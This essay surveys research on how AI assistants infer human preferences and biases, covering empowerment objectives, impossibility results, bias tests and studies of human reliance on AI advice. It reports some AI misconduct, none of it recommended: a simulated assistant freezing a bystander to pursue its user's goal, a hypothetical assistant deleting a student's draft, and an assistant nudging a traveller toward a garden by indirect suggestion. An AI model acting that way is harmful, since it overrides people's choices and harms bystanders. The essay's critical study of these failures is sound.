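*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who has two utility functions and weighs them slightly differently each time. Suppose staying scores 10 for freedom and 0 for security, leaving scores 0 and 10, and leaving with a raise scores 0 and 10.2. The weight on freedom averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how often this person would pick the second option in each pair, and what the Boltzmann rule predicts for the last pair if a single reward function has to match the first two pairs.

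| Choice | Two utility functions | One reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, or leave | 50% | 50% |
| Stay, or leave with a raise | 52% | 52% |
| Leave, or leave with a raise | 100% | 52% |

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person with several utility functions will look error-prone to an assistant that assumes only one. The apparent errors are largest where the person's values conflict. They note that developers usually collect preference data for language models by forcing people to pick one of two answers. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable and having the assistant learn several utility functions at once.

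This still treats a person's values as hidden quantities that an assistant can learn. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that there is no correct weighting of such values to discover. Spizzirri holds that assuming people have a utility function already commits one to a view of what values are like, and that learning several functions only postpones the difficulty. An assistant can discard any option that another option beats on every count, but to act it must choose among the rest by applying a weighting, picking arbitrarily or asking the person. Spizzirri objects that asking about every decision doesn't scale, but an adviser normally leaves each decision to the person anyway.

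People may also work out how to weigh their values only when they have to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on the situation and can be incomplete. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, and that they have several layers of preferences, so it is unclear which layer an assistant should serve. The traveller might want an easy afternoon and also want to become more adventurous. If an assistant suggests a distant garden and she comes to like the idea, the suggestion has helped to create a preference that AIAD would assume she already had.

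### Helping without inferring a goal

When there may be no objective to infer, an assistant could instead try to increase what a person can do. Researchers call this *empowerment* and measure it by the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, which is the number of bits of information an action gives about the later state. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to take either of two paths. Her choice carries one bit if the paths lead to different places, and none if a fallen tree forces her back to the hotel whichever path she takes. An assistant can restore the bit by clearing the tree, without knowing where she wants to go.

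Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants in simulations to increase a person's influence over future states. Their program learns to predict those states both with and without knowing the person's latest action. The assistant earns more reward when knowing the action makes a bigger difference to the prediction. Myers and colleagues call this *effective empowerment* because it depends on what the person tends to do, so someone who would always choose the same path has none, even if other paths are open.

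In one test, the assistant moved blocks out of the way of a simulated person walking to a goal. With five or more blocks, it outperformed both an earlier empowerment method and methods that inferred the person's goal or reward. Another test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The table shows average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random actions |
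|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred rewards was barely better than random in the first kitchen and much worse in the last, so it was a weak baseline. No real people took part.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule for some reward function, so it won't reassure anyone who doubts that people have one. It also assumes that people can reach every state and are equally likely to want any of them. Real people want some outcomes far more than others, and may give up options to get them. For example, Myers and colleagues mention that a family with a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but nobody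 wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming. Assistants often suggest a long block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair because part of it rests on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. Their method cuts off an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. It selects the longest passage after the cut whose total probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to write that passage and then stop. Nobody has to rate the suggestions or say what the program is for.

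When a language model played the programmer, this approach nearly tripled the model's success rate on hard problems, compared with an assistant trained to copy the programmer's next words regardless of how predictable they were. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try two assistants without knowing which was which. The baseline was an untrained model that wrote at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

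| | Empowerment | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Most participants (78 percent) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more than the baseline. But by these figures, each person accepted only about 17 of its suggestions, against 21 from the baseline, so its advantage was mainly that it interrupted less and left less to clean up. It also was not limited to obvious suggestions, since by Ellis and colleagues' formula, the threshold in this study allowed passages with a total probability as low as 6 percent, compared with 80 percent in the main simulations.

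A more basic problem is that people's mistakes can be predictable too. If an optimistic baker always prepares for 45 customers when 40 come, an assistant that completes whatever is predictable will fill in 45. This avoids imposing a theory of what the baker really wants, but it also leaves the wrong forecast uncorrected.

### Whose options count

Empowerment doesn't avoid value judgements either. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that moves boxes for one user on a small grid while a bystander tries to reach their own goals. Across 400 random layouts, it measures how often the bystander has less control than with an assistant that acts at random.

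| What the assistant could do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but the more powerful assistants did far more damage when they inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 96 percent in the last row arose because the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to remove it. They also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. This gave the bystander more control in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, but the user reached fewer goals. There is no correct answer to how much each person's control should count.

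Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make such choices openly. Their measure of a person's power covers a wide range of possible goals. It squares the probability that the person could achieve each goal, adds up the squares, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. Leaving aside a discount for delay, someone who can achieve either of two goals with certainty has one bit of power. Someone with a 50 percent chance at each of four goals has zero bits, although both would have one bit without the squaring. The definition therefore favours reliable options over numerous ones. A further rule favours shifting power from people with more of it to people with less.

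These may be good values, but another designer could choose different ones. Heitzig and Potham's assistant also needs a model of how people with each possible goal would behave, including the limits of their rationality. It therefore depends on a user model much as AIAD does, although it doesn't have to guess which goal someone has. Heitzig and Potham leave practical tests to a companion paper.

### Estimates for a single task

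Someone who accepts the objection can still infer preferences for a limited purpose. Infante and colleagues suggest calling this *regularisation*, which means making a person's inconsistent choices consistent enough for a model to use, without claiming to have found what the person truly wants. They compare it to fitting people into an economic model that allows each person one home address, although some have two and others have none. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. Spizzirri thinks a fixed objective is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision.

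De Peuter and Kaski's formula for planning a day trip multiplies an enjoyment score by a cost score, so it assumes that the traveller can trade off enjoyment against cost. For one day in a city, she probably can. A formula of this kind would suit someone deciding whether to emigrate much less well.

If ω is only a working summary of the traveller's taste, the assistant has less reason to dismiss her refusal as a bias. AIAD may lead her to a distant garden by first suggesting something halfway there. A more modest assistant would show her the garden, mention that it lies outside the area she has been considering, and drop the subject if she isn't interested. She would miss some gardens she would have loved, but she would also avoid detours based on a preference she may not have.

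An adviser can also leave a preferential gap unresolved. It could present two plans, explain that one has better gardens and the other less walking, and let the traveller choose or say that she can't compare them. An assistant that acts alone has to pick one. This is a reason to prefer advice even if people are bad at spotting mistakes, because when neither plan is better, there is no mistake to spot and the choice is hers. But the assistant has to list one plan first, and someone like Joe, who takes whatever is at the front of the counter, may choose it for that reason.

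## Can goals and biases be told apart from behaviour?

Suppose the traveller does have settled goals and an assistant watches her for years. It might learn to predict every choice she makes and still not know what she wants, because her behaviour depends on both her goals and how she pursues them, and the assistant sees only the behaviour.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. Together, R and p produce a *policy* π, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. The assistant knows π perfectly and has to infer R and p from it.

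Without further assumptions, we cannot distinguish a person's goals from their biases by observing their behaviour. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π for every reward function.

Such a planner may seem like a cheat, but nothing in the person's behaviour rules it out. Take someone who eats a slice of cake every afternoon:

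| How she chooses | What she wants | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rationally | Cake | Buy more cake |
| Perfectly perversely, always picking the worst option | No cake | Hide the cake |
| By habit, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Nothing |

All three explanations predict her behaviour exactly. Watching her in new situations won't help tell them apart, because π already covers what she does in those situations. If she refuses cake when she is ill, then under the first explanation she wants cake only when she is well, and under the second she wants it only when she is ill.

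Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the person's choices nor the best way to help. But here the explanations require opposite kinds of help. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

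### Why simpler explanations are no better

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A standard measure of an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it. By this measure, the explanation that the cake eater is perverse is about as simple as an explanation can be, although it seems needlessly complicated.

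Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. The three cake explanations come close to this minimum, since each adds only a few lines of code to the policy. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each product and each person.

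Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, but can't prove it. The conjecture would be false if the most compact description of human behaviour turned out to be a goal and a way of pursuing it. Their second argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If you reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. But the new explanation implies that the person wants the opposite. So a preference for simplicity can't settle even whether she likes or dislikes something.

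Other ways of favouring simplicity do no better. A rule that favours simple goals selects the habit explanation, in which she has no goal. A rule that favours simple planners allows both the rational and the perverse explanation. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't remove the problem either.

### Normative assumptions

To get further, an assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour that it can't learn from observation alone. The Boltzmann choice rule includes one such assumption, that people are more likely to choose what they want, which rules out the perverse cake eater. The assistant in the earlier museum and garden example also relied on one, because its hypotheses didn't include a traveller who hates museums and picks what she hates.

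People often agree about what someone wants and where that person is going wrong. The theorem applies to human observers too, so to agree they must share some normative assumptions, but they don't share all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. So whoever builds an assistant has to decide whose assumptions it will use.

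An assistant that could look inside a person's head would still have trouble telling their goals from their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. She would call in either case. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean, and a human brain has no such labels.

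### Why better prediction is not enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a simplified version of the problem, in which the assistant has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant has to find only a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

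Christiano is particularly concerned that ordinary progress in machine learning won't solve the problem of telling goals and biases apart. Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. But a program that perfectly predicted an architect's decisions could only design the same buildings, including the mistakes. To improve on the architect, it would need a way to identify the mistakes, which accurate prediction doesn't provide. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's errors "the main affair". He accepts that a crude model will do in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company.

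*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from data. The researchers simulated people moving around small mazes in which some squares carried rewards. One kind of person planned perfectly, and the others were overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted or easily tempted. Each kind also had a version that made random errors. The network had to work out both how the people planned and where the rewards were. A second program then planned as well as it could for the inferred rewards, and the researchers measured how much of the true reward it collected.

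| What the network started from | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People plan in a consistent way, well or badly | 3% |
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People follow the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| People plan almost perfectly, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| 7,000 mazes in which the goals were known | 90% |

The network in the first row recovered almost nothing, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues rearranged the walls, it predicted 72 percent of the perfect planner's moves, while no other version predicted more than 64 percent. Christiano had warned about this combination of good prediction and poor recovery. Training the network to imitate a perfect planner first, and then letting it adjust, raised the score from 3 to 86 percent, but starting from a perfect planner is a normative assumption.

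The network in the last row did slightly better, but it needed thousands of examples in which the person's goal was already known, as with the blueprints in the Minecraft experiment.

Shah and colleagues also found that learning the biases had a drawback, because neural networks were imprecise planners. When a person planned perfectly, an exact formula led to 98 percent of the possible reward, compared with 87 percent for the network that had learned from known goals. The formula assumed no bias, but it still reached at least 87 percent for biased people who made no random errors. It reached only 9 percent for someone who planned perfectly but made random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that assistants would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and relying on what psychologists already know.

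### A bias that looks like a different world

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that some ordinary biases are no easier to detect than the extreme case of a perverse planner.

Their simulated person repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, like a commuter who chooses between two buses that may or may not be on time. The commuter has a fixed perceptual bias. A punctual bus registers as punctual with probability *u*, and a late bus registers as punctual with probability *v*. If a route is really punctual with probability μ, the commuter therefore experiences it as punctual with probability

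ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, a route that is punctual half the time seems punctual 60 percent of the time, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. A route that is punctual 20 percent of the time seems punctual 42 percent of the time.

An unbiased commuter in another city might have two routes that really are punctual 60 and 42 percent of the time. Both commuters then have the same experiences with the same probabilities. If they start with the same beliefs and learn and choose in the same way, any given sequence of choices is as likely from one as from the other. An observer who sees only one commuter's choices and starts out 50 percent sure that this commuter is biased will still be 50 percent sure after a thousand mornings. Biechy and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, in which classifiers trained on records of up to 800 choices did no better than chance.

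Whether this matters depends on the bias:

| | True rate | Seems, if u = 0.9 and v = 0.3 | Seems, if u = 0.3 and v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Route B | 20% | 42% | 70% |

The first bias makes the commuter overrate both buses but still learn to take the better one. The second, much stranger bias leads the commuter to prefer the worse bus, so an assistant that relied on those choices would recommend route B.

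The proof assumes that the observer doesn't know how often the buses are late. An assistant with the bus company's records could compare them with the commuter's choices and notice the bias. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant has this kind of advantage, because it knows the map and the sales figures and has to infer only what is in the person's mind. It could not check a taste this way, because there are no records of how much a traveller ought to enjoy gardens.

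### Testing for a bias

An assistant that can intervene may learn more than one that only watches. Biechy and colleagues studied this for confirmation bias, which they model as a tendency to mistake failures for successes more often as the person's confidence grows. In one of their simulations, someone who expects an option to succeed half the time perceives 75 percent of its failures as successes, rising to 99 percent for someone who expects it to succeed 90 percent of the time.

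This bias can trap people. A simulated person chose among four options with success rates between 30 and 80 percent, and began with a good opinion of one that succeeded half the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the person got stuck on that option. After 1,000 rounds, the biased person had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs.

The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. Suppose the observer secretly makes the favourite option fail every time. An unbiased person soon gives up on it, while someone with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues compared two versions of this test:

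| | Person must keep choosing the option | Person chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds needed to tell the two types apart | 16 | 27 |
| Failures an unbiased person suffers | 16 | 10 |

Here, telling them apart means the probabilities of what they do differ by at least 90 percentage points. The theoretical guarantee requires many more rounds, 260.

These figures come from an extreme case, in which the biased person would initially recognise only about one staged failure in 3,600, by Biechy and colleagues' formula. They found that the test also works for weaker biases, but the two types become harder to separate as the bias weakens, and in some cases 600 rounds were not enough.

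The test can also fail completely for a fixed perceptual bias. Suppose a commuter sometimes misremembers a punctual bus as late but never a late bus as punctual, so that v = 0. Staged failures look the same to this commuter as to an unbiased one, so the observer learns nothing from them. If v is above zero, the biased commuter mistakes some staged failures for successes, and the two commuters are no longer equivalent. Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how many staged failures it would take to tell them apart. They also don't know whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

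Even 16 failures in a row would be too many for real users, who might become frustrated or stop using the assistant. Biechy and colleagues say that assistants should never fabricate outcomes, and should test people with their consent, at low stakes and with evidence they can verify. For example, an adviser could show the commuter the punctuality records and see whether they switch buses. Someone who keeps taking the late bus may be discounting the records, or may prefer that bus for its view.

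### What works when the possible biases are known

Assistants do much better if someone tells them in advance what kinds of bias to expect. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) model people who give in to temptation. The model divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, then changes their mind on the thirtieth day and takes the $100.

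In one example from Evans and colleagues, a man has lunch at a doughnut shop on two days and at a vegetarian café on a third, when he takes a long detour that avoids the doughnut shop. The detour makes little sense if he prefers doughnuts, as a count of his choices would suggest, but it makes sense if he wants to eat at the café and knows he is easily tempted. Their program gave a 59 percent probability that he preferred the café, whereas a model without temptation indicated that he preferred doughnuts.

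Evans and colleagues also showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the man preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this was not a clear majority. The man was also fictional, so there was no right answer to check against. The experiment shows that the program's inferences about temptation can roughly match people's, which is better evidence that the program and people share normative assumptions than that either is correct.

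One of these assumptions is about which of a person's conflicting wishes should count. Davey gives the example of people who say at bedtime that they want to get up early and exercise, but prefer to stay in bed when morning comes. The model of Evans and colleagues measures preferences before discounting for delay, so it counts the bedtime wish. Many people would agree with that choice, but a person's behaviour doesn't show which wish should count.

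An assistant can also accurately estimate the strength of a known type of limitation. In the memory experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the program's estimate of how fast a simulated person forgot was off by less than 0.01 after 100 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. This worked because different rates of forgetting led to recognisably different behaviour. Someone with a moderately bad memory looked at the object several times before leaving, someone with a worse one went back to check, and someone with none picked an exit at random without looking. But the program was given the maze, the person's goal and the way forgetting worked, and only had to choose among eleven possible values.

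Under these conditions, a bias can even make a goal easier to infer. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a driver who plans well ahead merges into the same lane whether or not they want to go fast, so an observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they want to go fast and stays in lane if they don't. In the paper's simulations of small random decision problems, seven of the eight types of irrationality tested could, at some strength and with enough data, reveal more about the reward function than perfect rationality did.

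Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. If the traveller always picks the better option, her choices show which of two sights she prefers but not by how much. Under the Boltzmann rule, she makes fewer mistakes when her preference is stronger, so an observer can estimate its strength from how often she makes them.

### The cost of a wrong model

Chan and colleagues also found that an assistant with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed only random errors. This is encouraging for AIAD, because psychologists may be able to identify common types of bias without measuring their exact strength in each person. Getting the type wrong is more serious. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated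 the work, but an assistant that knows only about impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines the related question of how much errors in the model of a person affect the inferred reward. Even rare slips can matter. Suppose the traveller is allergic to shellfish, so a seafood restaurant is worth ten points less to her than the café next door. By the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she would choose the restaurant about once in 22,000 times. But she picks it once in 150 times, because the two are close together on the map and her finger slips. An assistant whose user model leaves out such slips would conclude that the restaurant is worth only five points less. The model's predictions are wrong in fewer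 than one case in a hundred, but the assistant has underestimated the harm by half.

More data of the same kind would only make the assistant more confident in its mistake. It could find out about the allergy by asking her. It could also notice that she immediately removes the restaurant from her plan, but this works only if its user model allows for accidental taps.

### Language models as judges of rationality

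Language models are trained on a lot of writing about human mistakes, so developers might use one to supply the missing normative assumptions. Horter and colleagues, whose method gives less weight to judgements that look biased, tested how well this works. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most of them think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

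Horter and colleagues used questions like this to simulate human feedback in which the biased answer won three times out of four. They then trained a small language model on this feedback:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42% |
| After ordinary training on the biased feedback | 2% |
| After training that gave less weight to suspect judgements | 68% |

The result depended heavily on how well the language model judged which answers were biased. For the 21 types of bias that it recognised more than 85 percent of the time, the method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The gain was at most one point for the four types where its judgements were close to chance.

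For some types of bias, the judge consistently mistook the correct answer for the biased one. Horter and colleagues fixed this by checking its verdicts on 20 labelled examples of each type and reversing them where necessary. This is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about reversed signs, because the judge could separate the two kinds of answer, but identifying the mistaken kind required outside information.

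These tests also had known correct answers. The answer to the Linda problem follows from logic, and the people who wrote the other questions had decided in advance which answers were biased. Nobody has a correct answer of this kind for whether the person who promised to clean the house and went to a party instead was biased. A language model can be asked, but its answer will reflect the normative assumptions in its training. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer.

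A more capable model would probably recognise more biases, but it would still be subject to the theorem of Biechy and colleagues, which applies to any observer that sees only choices. In their experiments, language models that watched passively were no better than chance at identifying biased users. When given records of the staged failures, the models ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92 percent of the time, but they were less reliable at setting the threshold for calling a user biased.

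### What an adviser can claim to know

What an adviser can learn about a person therefore depends on its assumptions. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant could infer that a traveller was probably ignoring distant gardens because it assumed that she either did this or chose without that bias, and that she tended to pick what she liked. The conclusion is reasonable if those assumptions are.

The adviser has better grounds for its explanation of a person's choices when it can check part of that explanation against something other than those choices. It can compare a baker's forecast with past sales, or ask the traveller whether she has seen the garden on the map. Under the theorem, her answer is just more behaviour, and a perverse traveller would lie. But assuming that people usually tell the truth about what they have noticed is a much weaker assumption than a full theory of their biases.

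A wrong explanation still does less harm when the person can refuse the advice. If an adviser wrongly decides that the cake eater hates cake, it can only suggest an apple, and she can eat the cake anyway without having to prove that she likes it.

But her refusal may not correct the adviser's belief, because someone who hates cake and chooses badly would also turn down the apple. The adviser could keep offering apples indefinitely and treat each refusal as another bad choice.

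Refusing advice also protects people best when the adviser is wrong about their tastes, which they usually know better than it does, and works badly when they themselves are wrong about the world. The commuter who remembers late buses as punctual will reject good advice to take route A and accept bad advice to take route B. An adviser with the punctuality records has good reason to show the commuter the figures and raise the subject again. It has no comparable reason to persist with someone who would rather go to a party than clean the house. It can remind them of their promise, but it doesn't know that going is a mistake.

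## Do people reject bad advice?

The safety argument for advice depends on people refusing suggestions that would leave them worse off. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated travellers do this because their user model lets them judge fairly well how good each suggestion is. Real people may accept bad advice, in which case their right to refuse it doesn't protect them, or refuse good advice, in which case the assistant can't help them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls these failures overreliance and underreliance, and counts reliance as appropriate only if people avoid both. An experiment that records only how often people accept advice can't show whether they refuse bad advice in particular or advice in general.

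### Judging used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in an experiment with 240 people. Each participant judged whether the prices in 16 used-car listings, shown with photographs and technical details, were reasonable or too high. A language model gave its verdict on each car. Three car experts had set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the model was correct on 75 percent of them.

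Participants rejected 39 percent of the model's wrong verdicts, but also 28 percent of its right ones. Because the model was usually right, they rejected about two right verdicts for every wrong one. They made the right decision 64 percent of the time, and would have done so 75 percent of the time by accepting every verdict. Rejecting verdicts at these rates is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could be true of advice to have a risky operation.

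Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, and some saw short explanations.

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right verdicts | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Refused wrong verdicts | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Made the right decision | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The additions made people agree more often with a model that was usually right, so their decisions improved even though they caught fewer of its mistakes. If they had responded the same way to a model that was right less than about 47 percent of the time, their decisions would have got worse. De Peuter and Kaski expected an adviser to be understandable because it has to convince people. In this experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow correct verdicts but did not measurably help them spot incorrect ones.

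### People and AI together

People who work with an AI system often do worse than the system would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read newer experiments, all with generative AI, and covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the average difference in performance in standard deviations.

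| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The −0.35 figure comes from only 171 results because few of the experiments also tested the AI system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. Still, in two largely separate sets of experiments, people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

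This is weaker evidence against advice than it may seem, because researchers can't score an AI system working alone without a standard that doesn't depend on what each participant wants. The experiments therefore leave out the traveller's main advantage over her assistant, which is that she knows her own taste. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did outperform either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI system. In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

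People may also need practice in judging an adviser. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the experiments from the 2024 analysis, which it counts as 74 studies. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session and were never told whether they had been right. Only ten studies included groups that were told.

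When people saw the AI system's explanations but not the outcomes, people and the AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people saw both, the combination did better by 0.30, but this estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. None of these studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback on outcomes, so they can't show that the feedback caused the difference.

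### Noticing that an adviser is unreliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In some groups, the adviser was a language model that always argued for the right answer, and in others it was one that always argued for the wrong one. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

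| | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned whom to trust when they received feedback, but without it they showed no sign of noticing that a model had been wrong every time. Even with feedback, 61 percent of students in one experiment changed their minds on a model's advice about a question they had been unsure of, though the model had just been wrong four times in a row and they had been told so each time.

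The wrong advice was deliberate, because the researchers had instructed the models to argue for particular answers. An adviser that was simply mistaken might sound just as confident, but it would be unlikely to get every question wrong. The students couldn't tell whether the model had made errors or had been told to mislead them, and rated the two explanations almost equally likely.

In everyday life, feedback on advice often comes late or never. Someone who takes an assistant's career advice may not know for years whether it was good, and will never see how the alternative would have turned out.

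### Answers that people can't check

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline to answer questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. The table shows the results of one experiment in which some participants could consult the model.

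| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence rating | 30 | 76 |

Financial incentives helped a little. When people won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the model less often and got 17 percent of answers right instead of 10 percent. They would still have done better without the model.

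Trusting the model may have been reasonable, since participants couldn't check its answers and language models are right about many other things. But participants could have declined to answer, and people without access to the model declined far more often. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure has little reason to look for a second opinion.

People also seem willing to follow advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76 percent of those who did said they had followed its advice, but their well-being had improved no more than that of a control group who had discussed hobbies.

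The 76 percent is hard to interpret, because 60 percent of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The researchers also filtered out harmful suggestions, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have refused them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites some evidence that they might, from an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. But people can recognise a weak argument for themselves, which they can't do with the wrong colour for a uniform they don't remember.

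### Refusing good advice

In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) studied the opposite failure with 300 people who each played one of two games. In one game, the player makes a single offer for a company. The company's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and its value to the player is *x* times that. The seller knows what the company is worth to them and accepts any higher offer.

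When *x* is 1.6 and the seller accepts an offer of 60, the company is worth 30 to the seller on average, and therefore 48 to the player, who has paid 60 for it. Any offer loses money on average when *x* is below 2, so the best offer is 0. When *x* is above 2, the best offer is 100. Few people see this, and without advice, 36 percent of players offered 60 or more when *x* was 1.6.

A virtual adviser then told some players the best offer. Their offers improved, but only 35 percent were within ten points of the best one when *x* was below 2, and 43 percent when *x* was above 2. The other game asked for the probability that two students in a class share a birthday. After the adviser gave the correct answer, 28 to 38 percent of players' answers were still off by more than 20 percentage points.

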